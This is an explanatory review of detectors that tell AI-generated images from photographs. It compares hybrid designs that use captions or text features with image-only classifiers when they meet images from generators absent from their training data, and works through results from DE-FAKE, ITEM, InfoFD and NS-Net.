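# Hybrid and image-only detectors of AI-generated images when the generator changes

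## What is a hybrid detector, and what happens when the generator changes?

A detector of AI-generated images is a classifier that labels each image as real (usually meaning taken by a camera) or generated (produced by a model such as Midjourney or Stable Diffusion). Developers train it on both kinds of image, but the generated ones can only come from generators that already exist. New generators keep appearing, so a detector used for content moderation or media forensics soon has to label images from generators that were not in its training data. Generator shift means testing a detector on such images.

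Detection rates can drop sharply when the generator changes. *Towards Universal Fake Image Detectors that Generalize Across Generative Models* (Ojha, Li and Lee, 2023) examined a classifier that an earlier team had trained on images from ProGAN. ProGAN is a generative adversarial network (GAN), a generator trained against a second network that learns to detect its output. The classifier caught 62.91% of the generated images from CycleGAN, another GAN, but only 3.05% of those from a latent diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step. *Methods and Trends in Detecting Generated Images* (Mahara and Rishe, 2025) reviewed nine detectors that work on pixel patterns and credited only three with success on a different type of generator from the one in their training data.

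The problem persists with newer generators. In *SciFigDetect* (2026), a benchmark of AI-generated scientific figures, a detector called Effort that was trained on figures from Google's Nano Banana scored 97.57% on figures from that generator and 28.40% on figures from GPT.

It is also hard to predict which new generators a detector will struggle with. Bernabeu-Pérez, Lopez-Cuena and Garcia-Gasulla (2024), in *Present and Future Generalization of Synthetic Image Detectors*, trained five detectors of identical design, each on images from one generator or one pair of versions. Every detector caught over 97% of image patches from its own generator. The one trained on DALL-E 3 also caught 97.02% of patches from Midjourney 5 and 6, which come from a different company, while the one trained on Midjourney 1 and 2 caught only 51.51% of them. The generators' age explained more of this pattern than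 their family did.

Hybrid detectors are one proposed remedy. An image-only detector uses no text at any stage. A hybrid detector adds text, or high-level features that describe what the image depicts, to other image features. In *DE-FAKE*, Sha, Li and colleagues (2022) introduced the two labels and reported that the hybrid was more accurate on all four generators they tested. In *Leveraging Hierarchical Image-Text Misalignment for Universal Fake Image Detection*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue more generally that a detector which learns only visual patterns overfits to those of its training generators. *Multi-Feature Fusion Approach for Generative AI Images Detection* (2026) concludes that "hybrid multi-level approaches appear essential" if detection is to keep pace.

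The second half of the claim is that a hybrid's accuracy on real images, in particular, stays stable when the generator changes. This needs careful interpretation because the ProGAN classifier that missed almost all the diffusion images also labelled 99.61% of the real images correctly.

### From image to verdict

Most detectors work in three steps. An encoder, which is a neural network, turns the image x into a vector of numbers φ(x), its features. A small classifier turns the features into a score, for instance

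s(x) = σ(w · φ(x) + b)

where w holds one learned weight per feature, b is a learned constant, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. If the score exceeds a threshold, often 0.5, the detector labels the image generated.

Much depends on what the features capture. Low-level features are pixel, noise and frequency patterns that carry little information about the picture's subject. Semantic features describe what the picture shows, such as its objects, scene and style. *A Sanity Check for AI-generated Image Detection* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the white noise that a camera leaves during capture as a low-level example, and penguins on African grassland as an example of a semantic oddity.

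### Counting the errors

Real accuracy is the share of real images that the detector labels real, or one minus the false positive rate. Fake accuracy, also called recall, is the share of generated images that it labels generated. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two. The table scales the diffusion result from Ojha and colleagues to 10,000 real and 10,000 generated images.

| | Labelled real | Labelled generated | Share correct |
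|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real images | 9,961 | 39 | 99.61% (real accuracy) |
| 10,000 generated images | 9,695 | 305 | 3.05% (fake accuracy) |

Balanced accuracy is 51.33%. Tossing a coin would give 50%, and so would labelling every image real, which is nearly what this classifier did.

Plain accuracy can mislead even more when a test set holds more images of one kind. Yan and colleagues built the Chameleon test set from 14,863 real images and 11,170 generated ones that had fooled human annotators. *All Patches Matter, More Patches Better* (2025) splits earlier Chameleon results by class. Fusing, an image-only detector trained on Stable Diffusion 1.4, caught none of the generated images but labelled 99.96% of the real ones correctly, which gave it an overall accuracy of 57.07%.

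These figures all depend on the threshold. Raising it makes the detector label fewer images as generated, so real accuracy goes up and fake accuracy goes down. AUC doesn't depend on the threshold. It is the chance that a random generated image scores higher than a random real one, so 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is no better than chance. Suppose two real images score 0.1 and 0.2, and two generated images score 0.3 and 0.4. The AUC is 1, because both generated images score higher than both real ones. But at a threshold of 0.5, the detector labels all four images as real, so its fake accuracy is zero.

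For this reason, *REALIS* (Gushchin, Abud and colleagues, 2026) uses AUC as its main measure to compare 35 detectors on images from 42 recent generators, and reports false positives and recall separately. Its hardest test uses pairs of closely matched real and generated images that have been compressed, blurred or otherwise altered. On this test, the best conventional detector without extra training on the paper's data reached an AUC of 0.550. Even a good AUC would not be enough for someone who has to use a detector, because they must set a threshold before any images from the next generator arrive.

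A detector's accuracy on real images also depends on which real images are tested, even when no generator changes. Bernabeu-Pérez and colleagues trained a detector on images from several generators together. It correctly labelled 94.48% of Flickr photographs of people, 71.80% of landmark photographs, and 27.27% of 121 photographs that the team had collected by hand from Reddit and Flickr.

### CLIP, probes and captions

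Many detectors, image-only and hybrid alike, borrow their encoder from CLIP. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it at OpenAI on 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet. CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder whose output vectors lie in one shared space. Training takes a batch of N matching pairs and considers all N × N combinations of image and text. It pushes up the cosine similarity of the N true pairs and pushes down that of the N² − N mismatched ones. For an image vector I and a text vector T, cosine similarity is

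cos(I, T) = (I · T) / (|I| |T|)

which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

A detector can use a frozen CLIP image encoder, whose weights stay fixed during training. A linear probe is a single linear layer trained on the outputs of a frozen encoder. It corresponds to the scoring formula above with φ held constant. Ojha and colleagues trained one on 768 CLIP features. They also tried a version with no training, which stores the features of known real and generated images and gives a new image the label of its nearest neighbour by cosine distance. Linear probes are still a common baseline, and *Unleashing the Potential of Vision-Language Models for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) includes several.

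A probe of this kind counts as image-only because the detector receives no text during training or use, although CLIP's image encoder originally learned its features from text. A hybrid that uses CLIP may therefore differ from an older image-only detector in both its text input and its encoder, and a simple comparison cannot separate their effects.

Captioning models generate text from an image. BLIP, developed at Salesforce (Li, Li and colleagues, 2022, *BLIP*), encodes an image and then generates a description piece by piece. For a web photograph that came with the text "from bridge near my house", it produced "a flock of birds flying over a lake at sunset". The difference matters for detection because the photographer's text adds information that isn't in the pixels, while BLIP's caption contains only what the model could derive from the pixels and its own training. Neither text is strictly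 a prompt, which is the text someone gives a generator to produce an image. Sha and colleagues use "prompt" for both prompts and captions, so readers of their results have to keep track of which one they mean.

### Five designs under one name

Researchers apply "hybrid" and "multimodal" to at least five designs, which differ in where the text comes from and in whether there is any.

The original hybrid detector takes an image and the text supplied with it. Sha and colleagues encode the image with CLIP's image encoder and the text with its text encoder, join the two vectors end to end, and train a small neural network on the result. The text is the prompt for a generated image and, in their tests, a human-written caption for a real one. Images outside a test set rarely come with their prompts. Sha and colleagues suggest using the description a user posts with the picture instead, but a user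 who wants to deceive also controls that description.

Where no text exists, a captioning model can supply it. Sha and colleagues use BLIP as a fallback, and Zhang and colleagues build their whole detector, ITEM, on generated captions. ITEM computes CLIP vectors for the image and its caption, scales both to length one and subtracts:

D = I/|I| − T/|T|

The squared length of D is 2 − 2 cos(I, T), so D is short when I and T match well. ITEM repeats the subtraction for each object that the caption mentions, averages the results, adds the average to the whole-image vector and passes the sum to a two-layer classifier. The user provides only an image, and ITEM produces the text as an intermediate step.

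A detector can also use text only during training. Tan, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *C2P-CLIP*, generate captions for their training images, add the word "Camera" to those of real images and "Deepfake" to those of generated ones, and adjust CLIP's image encoder until its vectors match the altered captions. At test time, only the image encoder and a linear classifier run. Similarly, Wu, Zhou and Zhang (2023), in *Generalizable Synthetic Image Detection via Language-guided Contrastive Learning*, train an image encoder and a text encoder together on the labels "Real" and "Synthetic" and on short descriptions of each image, then freeze the image encoder and fit a linear probe. Both detectors take the same input as an image-only detector when in use, because text affects only their weights.

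Some hybrids combine semantic and low-level image features without using text. AIDE (Yan and colleagues) encodes the whole image with CLIP. Separately, it selects the patches with the highest and lowest frequencies and filters them for noise patterns. *CO-SPY* (Cheng, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) also uses CLIP features, but it gets its low-level signal by compressing and rebuilding the image with an autoencoder and measuring how the rebuilt pixels differ from the originals. It then weights the two sets of features with learned coefficients that vary from image to image.

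The remaining design is a vision-language model, a language model that accepts images and answers questions about them in words. FakeVLM, from *Spot the Fake* (2025), is a specialised model that labels an image and describes the visible flaws behind the label. General-purpose models can attempt the same task without special training. In the *SynCred-Bench* (2026) evaluation, each model receives an image and a fixed instruction to give a true-or-false verdict, a confidence and reasons. With only a verdict, the user has no threshold to adjust, and a stated confidence is at best a rough substitute for a score.

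Some detectors do not fit clearly into one design. LHSDet, from *Low, High, and Semantic-Level Vision-Language Learning for AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026), combines low-level features, high-level features and generated captions, and feeds them to a language model that answers a question about the image. SaySee, from *Must You See Fakes to Catch Fakes?* (2026), fits none of the five designs well. It takes pairs of written descriptions that differ only in whether they describe the image as real or generated, derives a direction in the encoder's space from them, and scores every image along that direction. The text does not describe the image being scored, and training uses no generated images.

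Evidence for one design is not evidence for the others. A detector that improves when given the true prompt may lose that gain when it has to use a generated caption instead. An improvement in AIDE or CO-SPY cannot show that text helps, because neither uses text. *When Eyes Betray AI* (2026) cites a gain of 2.7 percentage points on one benchmark when FakeVLM's developers replaced a linear classifier's output with free-form text, but that result concerns the form of the training target, not captions as input. Accuracy can also differ widely, even between detectors of the same design. On images from GPT-Image-2, *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) reports 75.3% for DE-FAKE, but 48.6% for FakeVLM and 74.3% for SIDA, which both build on a vision-language model.

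## What did the first direct comparison find?

The first evidence that hybrids cope better with new generators comes from DE-FAKE, the paper that introduced the terms "hybrid" and "image-only". Sha and colleagues released it in October 2022, revised it in January 2023 and presented it that November at CCS, a computer security conference. Like the ProGAN classifier described earlier, an existing GAN-trained classifier failed on the team's diffusion images. It scored about 50%, which the team took to mean that it had labelled every generated image real.

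### The set-up

Sha and colleagues wanted to know whether a detector trained on images from one generator could work on images from others. They took 20,000 photographs from MSCOCO, a large collection of everyday scenes with captions written by people, and gave the captions to Stable Diffusion as prompts. They then trained both detectors on the 20,000 photographs and 20,000 generated images.

The image-only detector was a ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network trained from random weights. The hybrid detector used a two-layer network to classify the joined CLIP vectors described earlier.

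In this design, a photograph and the image generated from its caption share the same text, so the classifier can't use the text alone to tell them apart. The text can help only through its relation to the picture, and the team found that generated images matched their prompts more closely than photographs matched their captions.

For testing, the team used Stable Diffusion and three generators that the detectors had not trained on. They prompted each with captions from MSCOCO and also from Flickr30k, a separate collection of about 32,000 captioned photographs. The three new generators were:

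- Latent Diffusion, a close relative of Stable Diffusion.
- GLIDE, a diffusion model whose public version handles prompts about people badly, because its developers had removed pictures of people from the training data.
- An unofficial reimplementation of OpenAI's DALL·E 2, trained on part of a public dataset. It ran so slowly that the team made only 1,028 images from MSCOCO captions and 300 from Flickr30k captions. For each of the other generators they made at least 13,000 per collection.

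They tested the hybrid once with the original text (prompts for generated images, human captions for photographs) and once with BLIP captions.

### The results

The table gives overall accuracy, with figures from the 2022 version of the paper.

| Generator | Source of captions | Image-only | Hybrid, original text | Hybrid, BLIP caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion (used in training) | MSCOCO | 91.3% | 95.8% | 93.0% |
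| | Flickr30k | 90.7% | 96.4% | 90.4% |
| Latent Diffusion | MSCOCO | 87.5% | 88.5% | 87.7% |
| | Flickr30k | 82.9% | 93.9% | 88.1% |
| GLIDE | MSCOCO | 62.3% | 89.0% | 83.7% |
| | Flickr30k | 59.8% | 92.0% | 82.9% |
| DALL·E 2 (reimplementation) | MSCOCO | 52.4% | 90.9% | 78.1% |
| | Flickr30k | 52.3% | 83.1% | 53.1% |

With the original text, the hybrid was ahead in every row. Averaged over the three new generators, it led by 22 percentage points on MSCOCO (89.5% against 67.4%) and by 25 on Flickr30k (89.7% against 65.0%). With BLIP captions, the lead was 16 points on MSCOCO and 10 on Flickr30k.

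Most of this lead comes from GLIDE and DALL·E 2. On Latent Diffusion images from MSCOCO captions, the two detectors were about level. Sha and colleagues offer a likely reason. They averaged the frequency patterns of 2,000 images from each generator and found that Stable Diffusion's and Latent Diffusion's looked alike, while GLIDE and DALL·E 2 each had a distinct pattern. Latent Diffusion's images would therefore contain many of the patterns that an image-only detector had learned from Stable Diffusion. Of the three new generators, only GLIDE and DALL·E 2 were a demanding test of generator shift.

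The result also depended on which generator supplied the training images. Detectors trained on GLIDE images failed on images from the other generators.

### When the original text is missing

The two hybrid columns use the same image encoder and differ only in the text. For GLIDE, replacing the original text with BLIP captions lowered the hybrid's score by 5 points on MSCOCO and 9 on Flickr30k. For DALL·E 2 on Flickr30k, it lowered the score by 30 points, leaving the hybrid less than a point ahead of the image-only detector. That test had only 300 generated images, but chance alone is very unlikely to produce a 30-point gap.

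The 2023 version of the paper states that the hybrid "can always achieve much better performance". The 2022 figures support this for the original text, except on Latent Diffusion, where the hybrid led by only one point. They don't support it for BLIP captions, where the hybrid was slightly behind in one row and less than a point ahead in two others.

Part of the problem may be that the classifier was trained on human captions but then given BLIP's. Caption quality also matters. When the team sorted the BLIP captions into five groups by their cosine similarity to the image, accuracy generally rose with similarity and then levelled off.

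With no prompt, the hybrid's accuracy on GLIDE images was 62.1%, about the same as the image-only detector's. This suggests that the text contributed a good deal. But a network trained on pairs of images and texts may also do badly simply because half its usual input is missing.

### Small training sets, source identification and art

The hybrid needed far fewer training images. It reached 83.0% on Stable Diffusion images with only 500 training images. It reached 79.2% on Latent Diffusion images with 1,000 and 88.5% with 40,000.

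In the most striking comparison, a hybrid trained on 500 images scored 71.4%, while an image-only detector trained on 40,000 scored 52.3%. Sha and colleagues label the graph for this comparison GLIDE, but 52.3% is close to their image-only result for DALL·E 2, and their result for GLIDE was 62.3%. The label or one of the figures is presumably a mistake, but the hybrid is ahead either way.

The team also trained versions to identify an image's source as real, Stable Diffusion, Latent Diffusion or GLIDE. Every generator in this test was also in the training data. On MSCOCO, the image-only version scored 86.4%, while the hybrid scored 93.6% with the original text and 90.3% with BLIP captions. The task is different, so these scores are not directly comparable with those in the table, but the 7-point gap between the image-only version and the hybrid with the original text is much smaller than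 the gap on GLIDE and DALL·E 2.

The earlier images all showed the kind of scene that people photograph and post online. The team also ran one small test on art, using 50 human artworks and 50 Stable Diffusion artworks from the internet. No prompts were available, so the hybrid used BLIP captions. It scored 69.0% and the image-only detector scored 71.0%, a difference of two images, which is far too small to rank them. But both scored more than 20 points lower than they had on Stable Diffusion's imitations of MSCOCO photographs, where each had scored above 90%.

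### Conflicting figures

Some of the numbers differ within and between versions of the paper. In the introduction to the 2023 version, accuracy on DALL·E 2 is 55.4% for the image-only detector and 88.5% for the hybrid with original prompts. In the results section, the image-only figure is 52.2% in one place and 52.6% in another, and the hybrid's is 90.9%. For source identification, the hybrid's accuracy on MSCOCO with the full training set appears as both 93.6% and 94.6%.

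The largest discrepancy is in the image-only detector's score on Latent Diffusion images from Flickr30k captions, which was 82.9% in the 2022 version and 87.1% in the 2023 version. If the hybrid's score with BLIP captions stayed the same, its lead on these images would shrink from 5.2 points to 1.0. The gaps on GLIDE and DALL·E 2 remain large despite these discrepancies, but differences of a few points in the table are weak evidence.

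### What else differed between the detectors

The main weakness of the comparison is that the detectors differ in their image encoders as well as in their use of text. The ResNet-18 was trained from scratch on at most 40,000 images, while the hybrid started from CLIP's pretrained encoders. This pretraining seems especially likely to explain the hybrid's advantage with small training sets. In *Raising the Bar of AI generated Image Detection with CLIP*, Cozzolino (2024) reports that a CLIP-based detector trained on a handful of example images from a single generator generalised well to others, including DALL-E 3 and Midjourney v5. To isolate the effect of text, Sha and colleagues would have needed an image-only detector built on the same CLIP image encoder.

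Another difference is the size of the generators' images, which was 512 by 512 pixels for Stable Diffusion and 256 by 256 for all the others. A detector trained on the larger size might have learned patterns that are absent at the smaller one. But size can't fully explain the image-only detector's failures, because that detector scored 87.5% on Latent Diffusion's smaller images.

The DALL·E 2 results are also weak evidence about OpenAI's own DALL·E 2, because an unofficial model with different training data may differ in the traces it leaves in images and in how closely it follows prompts.

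### What the figures imply about real images

The results give one overall accuracy per test, without separate figures for real and generated images. If each test used equal numbers of both, as the team's reading of the 50% score implies, overall accuracy A equals balanced accuracy, (R + F) / 2, where R is accuracy on real images and F is accuracy on generated images. F cannot exceed 100%, so R must be at least 2A − 100%. On this assumption, accuracy on real images in the Stable Diffusion and MSCOCO test was at least 82.6% for the image-only detector, 91.6% for the hybrid with original text, and 86.0% for the hybrid with BLIP captions.

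These limits should carry over to the other generators. The MSCOCO tests use the same trained detector and take their photographs from the same collection, whichever generator made the other half of the images, so real accuracy should barely change. When the image-only detector's overall accuracy fell to 52.4% on DALL·E 2, nearly all of the loss must have been in fake accuracy. If real accuracy was still at least 82.6%, fake accuracy was at most 22.2%.

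The hybrid's large lead on new generators was therefore mostly a lead in catching generated images. It may also have been better on photographs, but the figures can't settle that, because either detector's accuracy on them could have been anywhere from 91.6% to 100%. Changing the generator should not make either detector less accurate on a fixed collection of photographs, and the figures don't support the claim that only the hybrid stayed steady on them.

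### Later tests of DE-FAKE

Sha and colleagues published a trained encoder and classifier, with code for training new versions. The test command takes an image but no caption, so users have to rely on generated text and should not expect the accuracy in the table's "original text" column.

Later results vary widely. When Ha, Passananti and colleagues (2024) tested the method on art in *Organic or Diffused*, it scored well below the 75.3% on GPT-Image-2 images mentioned earlier. They trained their own version of DE-FAKE on images that Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), a later model in the Stable Diffusion series, had made from MSCOCO captions. It scored 92.44% on further SDXL images made from MSCOCO captions, close to the accuracy that the original paper reported on images from the generator used for training.

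Ha and colleagues then collected 280 works from 53 human artists in seven styles, including anime, oil painting, watercolour and photography. They captioned a selection of these works with BLIP, corrected the captions that missed the style, and used the captions to prompt five generators: SDXL, versions of SDXL adapted to particular styles, DALL-E 3, Midjourney v6 and Adobe Firefly. The generators produced 350 images.

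On this set, DE-FAKE's overall accuracy was 50.32%. It did badly on both real and fake images, correctly classifying 58.21% of the real ones and 44.00% of the fake ones. The original paper did not report these two figures separately.

The change of generator explains little of this drop. Accuracy was only 50.3% on art from SDXL, the generator that had supplied the training images, and 46.43% on art from the others. It fell about 42 points when the test images changed from MSCOCO scenes to art, and about 4 more when the generator changed too. Ha and colleagues attribute the drop to the training data, because images made from MSCOCO captions look very different from art. Their result agrees with the small artwork test in the original paper, where accuracy also fell sharply without any change of generator.

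DIRE, a research detector that uses no text, also failed. It runs an image through a diffusion model and measures how much the image changes. Its most accurate version reached 55.40% accuracy by labelling nearly everything as generated, including 99.29% of the human works. Hive, a commercial classifier, could tell the images apart, with 98.03% accuracy and no human works mislabelled. Ha and colleagues suggest that Hive did better because its training data was larger and more varied.

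## Why might text help separate real from generated images?

The papers behind these detectors give three accounts of how text relates to real and generated images. In one, a generated image matches its text better than a photograph does, and in another it matches worse. In the third, generated images are closer than real ones to any text at all, even random letters. The accounts could all be true, though they appear to conflict, because each is about a different kind of text.

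### Prompts, random letters and generated captions

Sha and colleagues argue that a photograph always contains details that its caption leaves out, while an image generated from a prompt may contain little beyond the prompt. To check this, they took 2,000 MSCOCO captions, each with its photograph, and had Stable Diffusion generate an image from each caption. They used CLIP to measure the cosine similarity between the caption and each of the two images, then converted the pair of similarities into shares that add up to 1:

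p(generated) = exp(s_g) / (exp(s_g) + exp(s_r))

Here s_g is the generated image's similarity to the caption and s_r is the photograph's. A share above 0.5 means the generated image is closer to the caption. The generated images had clearly higher shares, and the team concluded that text gives the detector an "anchor" to compare the image with.

This comparison is easier than detection because it uses two images with the same caption. A detector receives one image at a time, and the similarity between image and caption also varies with the subject and the wording. CLIP may also give these particular images higher similarity scores, since Stable Diffusion uses CLIP's text encoder to encode prompts.

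Qin, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal Conditional Information Bottleneck for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection*, encoded 1,000 strings of 30 to 70 random letters with CLIP and averaged the vectors. Even though the text was meaningless, the average was closer to images from several generators than to photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. They call this effect CLIP's "bias" and write that its cause remains unclear.

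Zhang and colleagues, whose detector ITEM uses generated captions, report that generated images match such captions less well than real images do. For GAN images and deepfakes, they point to blur and distortion that a caption doesn't describe. For diffusion images, they argue that the picture contains only what the prompt mentioned, while captions miss some of the complexity of real scenes. Sha and colleagues start from almost the same observation, which seems to imply the opposite, that real images should match their captions less well. Zhang and colleagues support their claim with example images and the detector's accuracy, not with average similarities for each class.

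Kang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic-Aware Reconstruction Error for Detecting AI-Generated Images*, assume the opposite about generated captions, that generated images match them better than real images do. Both they and Cazenavette, Sud and colleagues (2024), in *FakeInversion*, credit this finding to Sha and colleagues. But the 2,000-caption experiment used the original captions, which people had written for the photographs and which then served as prompts, so it doesn't settle whether the finding holds for captions that a model derives from each image.

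| Account | Text compared with the image | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Sha and colleagues | Original caption, also used as the prompt | Generated images match better |
| Qin and colleagues | Random letters | Generated images match better |
| Zhang and colleagues | Caption generated from the image | Generated images match worse |

### Is the match specific to the prompt?

If even random letters are closer to generated images, the gap that Sha and colleagues measured may have little to do with how faithfully the generator followed the prompt. Shuffling the prompts would test this. Let G and R be the generated image and the photograph for one caption T, and let T′ be the caption of an unrelated pair. The part of the gap that is specific to the prompt is

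[cos(G, T) − cos(R, T)] − [cos(G, T′) − cos(R, T′)]

averaged over many pairs. If the result is close to zero, generated images are simply closer to text in general. If the second bracket is close to zero, the gap really does depend on the prompt.

Some evidence from Qin and colleagues points to a general effect. They averaged the captions of real images from one large collection and the prompts of generated images from another. The generated images were slightly closer to the average real-image caption than to the average of their own prompts.

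However, the effect depends on the layer of CLIP's image encoder. The encoder they used has 24 layers, numbered 0 to 23, and the gap with random text was largest at layer 11 and close to zero at the final layer. Sha and colleagues used CLIP's standard output, which comes from the final layer, so the random-text effect may be too weak there to explain their result. Measuring how much of their gap is specific to the prompt would require running the shuffled test on the same output.

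Research on image search independently supports the idea that models tend to match text more closely to generated images than to photographs. In *Invisible Relevance Bias*, Xu, Deng and colleagues (2023) merged the five captions of each photograph in Flickr30k and MSCOCO into one prompt, generated several images from it and kept the one most similar to the photograph. Human judges on Flickr30k found the photograph more relevant to the caption in 46.25% of cases, the generated image in only 13.75%, and the two equally relevant in the rest. Yet search models tended to rank the generated images higher. For the top result, FLAVA scored 37.61 out of 100 on generated images and 5.44 on photographs. The size of the bias varied a lot between models, and BEIT-3 showed almost none at the top position.

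The team then trained one search model to stop ranking generated images higher and examined how this changed the images' vectors. The change was similar for images with very different subjects. When they added the reverse of this change to the vectors of photographs in the original model, that model began to rank photographs above generated images. This suggests that, at least in that model, generated images share a shift that raises their similarity to text, whatever they show.

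Generated images that closely match their prompts are not necessarily easier to detect. *MiraGe* (2025) tested a multimodal detector of the same name on 1,000 images from each of three recent generators. Accuracy was 97.5% for Infinity, whose images had the lowest average CLIP similarity to their prompts (0.2624), and 93.5% for Stable Diffusion 3.5, whose images had the highest (0.2718). Three generators are too few to establish a trend, and they differ in many other ways.

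### How ITEM uses a generated caption

ITEM can succeed even if its premise about alignment is wrong, because its classifier's input is built from the scaled difference between image and caption vectors, D = I/|I| − T/|T|, for the whole image and for each object. Each vector has 768 numbers. BLIP-2, a successor to BLIP, writes the caption, and an object detector called GLIP finds the objects. The whole image and the average over objects have equal weight, and Zhang and colleagues train only the final two-layer network.

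The scaling removes differences in length. For example, the image vector (3, 4) and the text vector (6, 8) point in the same direction, but subtracting them before scaling leaves a vector of length 5. After scaling, both are (0.6, 0.8) and D is zero. If the text vector is (4, 3) instead, it becomes (0.8, 0.6) and D is (−0.2, 0.2).

The length of D measures how badly the image and caption match, but the classifier receives all 768 numbers in D, which also encode its direction. So it can use any consistent difference in D between real and generated images. This difference might be a worse match, a better match, or a trace of the generator that is present in I and absent from T. High accuracy therefore doesn't show that generated images match their captions worse than real images do.

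Zhang and colleagues trained ITEM on ProGAN images and tested it on 16 sets of images from GANs, diffusion models and a deepfake method. It averaged 90.90% accuracy, compared with 87.17% for UniFD, Ojha and colleagues' linear probe on CLIP image features. ITEM led by about 10 points on StyleGAN2 and 8 to 10 points on three versions of GLIDE, but trailed on GauGAN, with 93.79% against 99.45%. On 12 further sets, ITEM averaged 87.29% and UniFD averaged 79.55%.

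The team also varied parts of the design:

- **Whole image or objects:** Each worked well alone, and using both worked best.
- **Captioning model:** Replacing BLIP-2 with BLIP or LLaVA, a vision-language model, lowered performance only slightly.
- **CLIP version:** Larger image encoders did better.
- **Training images:** Training on the diffusion model ADM instead of ProGAN gave similar results.

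None of these tests removed the caption. ITEM also has a two-layer network where UniFD has a single linear layer, so ITEM's 3.7-point lead may not come from the text.

A detector built on the opposite premise also works well. Kang and colleagues caption an image with BLIP, add noise to it and have Stable Diffusion rebuild it using the caption. They expect photographs to change more than generated images, because a caption such as "a dog running in the snow" leaves out the breed, the pose and the background. Their classifier takes the image and the difference between it and the rebuilt version. After training on Stable Diffusion 1.4, it averaged 93.17% accuracy across the eight generators in GenImage, a standard benchmark, while DE-FAKE averaged 74.60%. Because the classifier also uses the original image, this accuracy is not direct evidence for their premise either.

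### How InfoFD uses text during training

InfoFD, the detector that Qin and colleagues built on CLIP's bias, needs no text when in use. It is an information bottleneck: it compresses the image features X into a smaller representation Z, which should keep whatever helps to predict the label Y (real or generated) and discard the rest. Mutual information, written I(A; B), is the amount by which knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. A standard bottleneck minimises I(Z; X) − β I(Z; Y), where β sets the balance between compression and prediction. The two goals can conflict, and compression may destroy useful information. InfoFD therefore minimises

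I(Z; X | T, Y) − β I(Z; Y)

where T is text and the vertical bar means "given". The penalty now applies only to what Z retains about the image beyond what the text and the label already account for.

Computing these quantities exactly is impractical, so the team approximates them. They average text vectors into one target for real images and another for generated images. Training pulls each class's average representation towards its target and also uses a standard classification loss to encourage correct labels.

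The two targets may overlap, which would blur the classes. To prevent this, Qin and colleagues apply Gram–Schmidt orthogonalisation, which subtracts from one vector the part that lies along the other:

μ₁ = t₁

μ₂ = t₂ − [(t₂ · μ₁) / (μ₁ · μ₁)] μ₁

If t₁ is (1, 0) and t₂ is (0.8, 0.6), then μ₂ is (0, 0.6), which is at right angles to μ₁. InfoFD also mixes each batch's text vectors with those from earlier batches, so that individual prompts don't move the targets much.

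After training on Stable Diffusion 1.4 images, InfoFD averaged 97.82% accuracy on GenImage, with 97.52% on real images and 98.11% on fake ones. The next best detector, AIDE, scored 86.88% with its published weights. But when Qin and colleagues trained InfoFD on ProGAN and tested it on 16 generators, it scored 86.35%, slightly below CO-SPY's 87.75%. Moderate JPEG compression (quality 90) cut InfoFD's accuracy on GenImage to 75.52%. Average precision, which measures ranking without using a threshold, was still 94.13%, so much of the accuracy loss came from a threshold that no longer suited the scores.

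The team also trained versions with different text. The table gives the average accuracy on GenImage over three runs, with the standard deviation.

| Text used in training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (labels only) | 93.50% ± 2.53 |
| Each image's own prompt | 94.38% ± 1.59 |
| Random characters | 95.52% ± 0.72 |
| "An image of real" or "An image of fake" | 96.53% ± 0.30 |
| InfoFD's running averages | 97.82% ± 0.15 |

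The images' own prompts did no better than random characters, and the differences among the first three rows are small compared with the variation between runs. Qin and colleagues write that random characters beat both kinds of meaningful text, but class descriptions did better in their results. They also cite Wu and colleagues, whose language-guided detector worked almost as well with random characters. In these detectors, text seems to help mainly because it gives training two stable, distinct targets, and much less because of what it means.

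### Text as a correction for content

Text might also help by telling the detector what the picture shows, even when the text gives no hint of where the picture came from. *OmniAID* (2025) models a generated image as

X = G(S, F) + ε

where S is the content, F is the trace left by the generator, and ε is noise from later steps such as compression and resizing. A real image has no F. The detector needs to find F, but S differs greatly from one image to the next and can hide it. If text describes S, the detector can subtract some of that variation.

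Yan, Wang and colleagues (2025) show in *NS-Net* how content can mislead a detector. They collected 1,000 photographs and generated 1,000 images from BLIP captions of those photographs. The real and generated images were hard to separate in a plot of CLIP's image features, but they formed clearly separate clusters when the generated images came from unrelated prompts. CLIP's apparent ability to detect generated images may therefore come partly from differences in subject matter between the real and generated images in a test set.

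Their detector, NS-Net, uses text to remove content. It captions each image with BLIP, encodes the caption with CLIP and projects the image features onto the space at right angles to the text. For an image vector f and a single text vector t, this amounts to

f′ = f − [(f · t) / (t · t)] t

which is the same subtraction as in Gram–Schmidt orthogonalisation, applied here to the image. As a check, the team used the image features to recognise objects in ImageNet. Accuracy fell from 72.04% to 15.36% after the projection, so the text had removed much of the content. NS-Net beat the best earlier detector by 5.0 points on images from 47 generators, but it also selects informative patches and adjusts CLIP's image encoder, so the projection is only one possible cause. ITEM's subtraction of the caption vector may work partly in the same way.

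An example with invented numbers shows how much such a correction could help. Suppose a detector's score is the sum of the generator's trace, the content and random noise. The trace adds 2 to the score of every generated image and nothing to a real one. Content and noise are normally distributed, with standard deviations of 2 and 1. Their combined standard deviation is √(4 + 1) ≈ 2.24.

Someone sets the threshold so that 5% of real images score above it. Recall is then

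recall = Φ(gap / standard deviation − 1.645)

where the gap is the trace's contribution to the score, Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a value, and 1.645 is the point that leaves 5% above it. Now suppose that text lets the detector remove 64% of the variance due to content. The variance from content falls from 4 to 1.44, and the total standard deviation falls to √2.44 ≈ 1.56. Finally, suppose a new generator leaves a trace only half as strong.

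| | Without text | With text |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of scores | 2.24 | 1.56 |
| Recall on the original generator (gap of 2) | 23% | 36% |
| Recall on the new generator (gap of 1) | 12% | 16% |
| Real images labelled generated | 5% | 5% |

Text improves recall on both generators but doesn't make the detector more stable. When the generator changes, text's lead in recall shrinks from 13 points to 4, and recall falls by more than half with text and by about half without it. Correcting for content would therefore help a detector before and after the change, but would not by itself explain a lead that grows when the generator changes.

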